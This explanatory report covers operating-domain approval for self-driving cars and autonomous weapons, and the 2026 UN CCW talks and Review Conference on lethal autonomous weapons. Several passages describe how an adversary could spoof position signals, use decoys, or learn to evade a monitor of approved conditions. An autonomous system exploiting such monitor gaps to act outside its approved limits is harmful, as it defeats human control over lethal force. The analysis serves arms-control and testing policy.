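Simulation is less risky when testers use it to decide where to run real trials. If most failures in 18,000 simulated runs occur in two of the 60 combinations, testers can concentrate on those two. They should keep some trials for the rest, since the simulator may leave out whatever causes failures there.

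### Approval for stated operating conditions

Conditions multiply for self-driving cars too, so regulators approve a system for only some of them. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It may specify types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and a geographical area.

When UN Regulation No. 157 began in 2021, it allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes. An amendment later raised the speed limit to 130. The car has to detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, alert the driver to take over, and bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. California's deployment rules similarly require driverless cars to be incapable of operating autonomously outside their declared domain.

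Software updates to cars are a civilian counterpart to retraining. Under UN Regulation No. 156, carmakers must track which software versions belong to an approved vehicle and assess whether an update affects the approval.

Armies could copy much of this. A military approval could state the software version, platform, task and surroundings that the evidence covers, and anyone who wanted to use the system outside those limits would have to supply more evidence. In the earlier example, an army that needed only six of the 60 combinations could test those with about 1,800 trials and leave the other 54 unapproved.

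But the civilian system depends on nobody trying to push the car out of its domain. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of departures from the approved conditions. If departures occur by chance on one mission in 100, one mission in 2,000 will have an undetected departure. If an enemy can cause them on half of all missions, with smoke or false signals for instance, the figure rises to one mission in 40. An enemy who studies the monitor may also learn to cause departures that it is less likely to detect. Stopping safely is also less useful in combat, because a stationary vehicle is easy to capture or destroy.

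An opponent can also cause failures inside the approved conditions, as the marines did when they fooled the Squad X detector without fog or darkness. Three hundred successful trials against one team of testers support a low failure rate against that team's tactics, but the next opponent may use different ones. A military approval should therefore list the countermeasures that testers tried, and lapse or return to review when the enemy introduces one that is not on the list.

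### The limits in the UN expert group's text

International talks have focused on limits that resemble an operational design domain. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) would require states to restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. It would limit operation to "a defined perimeter" and call for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It would also bar the system from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning,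 without human intervention. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group, had supported similar limits in an earlier draft.

An enemy can undermine some of these limits more easily than others. An onboard clock can enforce a time limit without any outside signal. A drone that checks its position by satellite may leave its permitted area if the enemy falsifies the signal. A limit on target types depends on recognition software, which the enemy may be able to fool with decoys.

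The group adopted its final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, after the chair had dropped or softened several provisions. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

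Anyone relying on the December limits has to check them against the adopted report. France's list of gaps includes limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters and details of testing and evaluation, but not limits on targets, duration and area, which suggests that some form of those limits remained in the report.

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life. Shortly before adoption, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its main function. A remote-controlled gun that could also fire by itself would therefore be covered, even if the army said it would never use that mode.

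The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have identified, such as one enemy formation, and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. A drone that searches a district for any tank fits the description, but one sent against a specific column that an officer has picked out may not. This could matter for reuse because the same drone might fit the description under some orders and not others, although the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it would fit in both cases.

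Italy's disarmament mission (2026) presented the result as an agreement by all 128 parties to the convention on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use, but the elements are not binding. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

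### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the bargaining and describes how the main proposal changed over the week. Magnus Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

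| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

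Løvold reports that Russia objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while campaigners called it a diluted mandate.

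The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners' reaction suggests. The convention works by consensus, so any state could have blocked a treaty at the end of formal negotiations too. Treaty supporters suffered a more serious loss when the text dropped the reference to prohibitions and the presumption, in one of Friday night's drafts, that the result would be a protocol.

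### What states want, and why

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia both argue that existing law is sufficient, though their positions are not identical. The US delegation wanted experts to examine in more detail how existing rules apply, with more meeting time, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its reasons were that the technology is changing quickly and that states have different treaty obligations, so the text has to distinguish accurately between law and policy. At the conference, it preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions.

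Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The claim about reduced harm depends on how well the weapons perform where armies use them, and Russia's statement included no measurements.

European governments differ in emphasis. Austria wants binding rules because it fears that differing national interpretations would weaken the law. It argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legal and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but sought a mandate that everyone could accept. The United Kingdom stressed legal, military and technical expertise and broad support, and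 did not call for a treaty in its September statement. Italy regretted that the report was not more ambitious but thought negotiators could refine its broad characterisation.

Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in leading the push for a binding protocol. Supporters believe that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, and that rules that place duties on people and states leave gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. South Africa added that further delay was hard to justify after more than ten years of talks.

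Counts of supporting states vary because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) records that over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots noted in August that 66 of these states were parties to the convention, or about half of its members.

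Several other military powers were wary of new law or of moving too quickly. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. China supported further development of the rules, provided everyone agreed on the mandate.

The argument that existing law is enough is weakest on reuse. Article 36 requires a review of new weapons but doesn't specify when a retrained policy becomes one, and the United States itself wants more work on that question. States could answer it without a treaty by agreeing on a technical standard for re-review, and they wouldn't have to settle whether to ban weapons that target people first. The US proposals for subgroups and exchanges of practice would suit this work. But without a binding rule, a state could ignore the standard whenever it became inconvenient.

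Treaty supporters could also leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. This would remove the veto, but the United States and Russia could decline to join the resulting treaty, as they did with the mine ban. South Africa wants binding rules, but it warned in September against moving the talks for reasons such as avoiding a veto, saying that separate forums would deepen the divisions between states.
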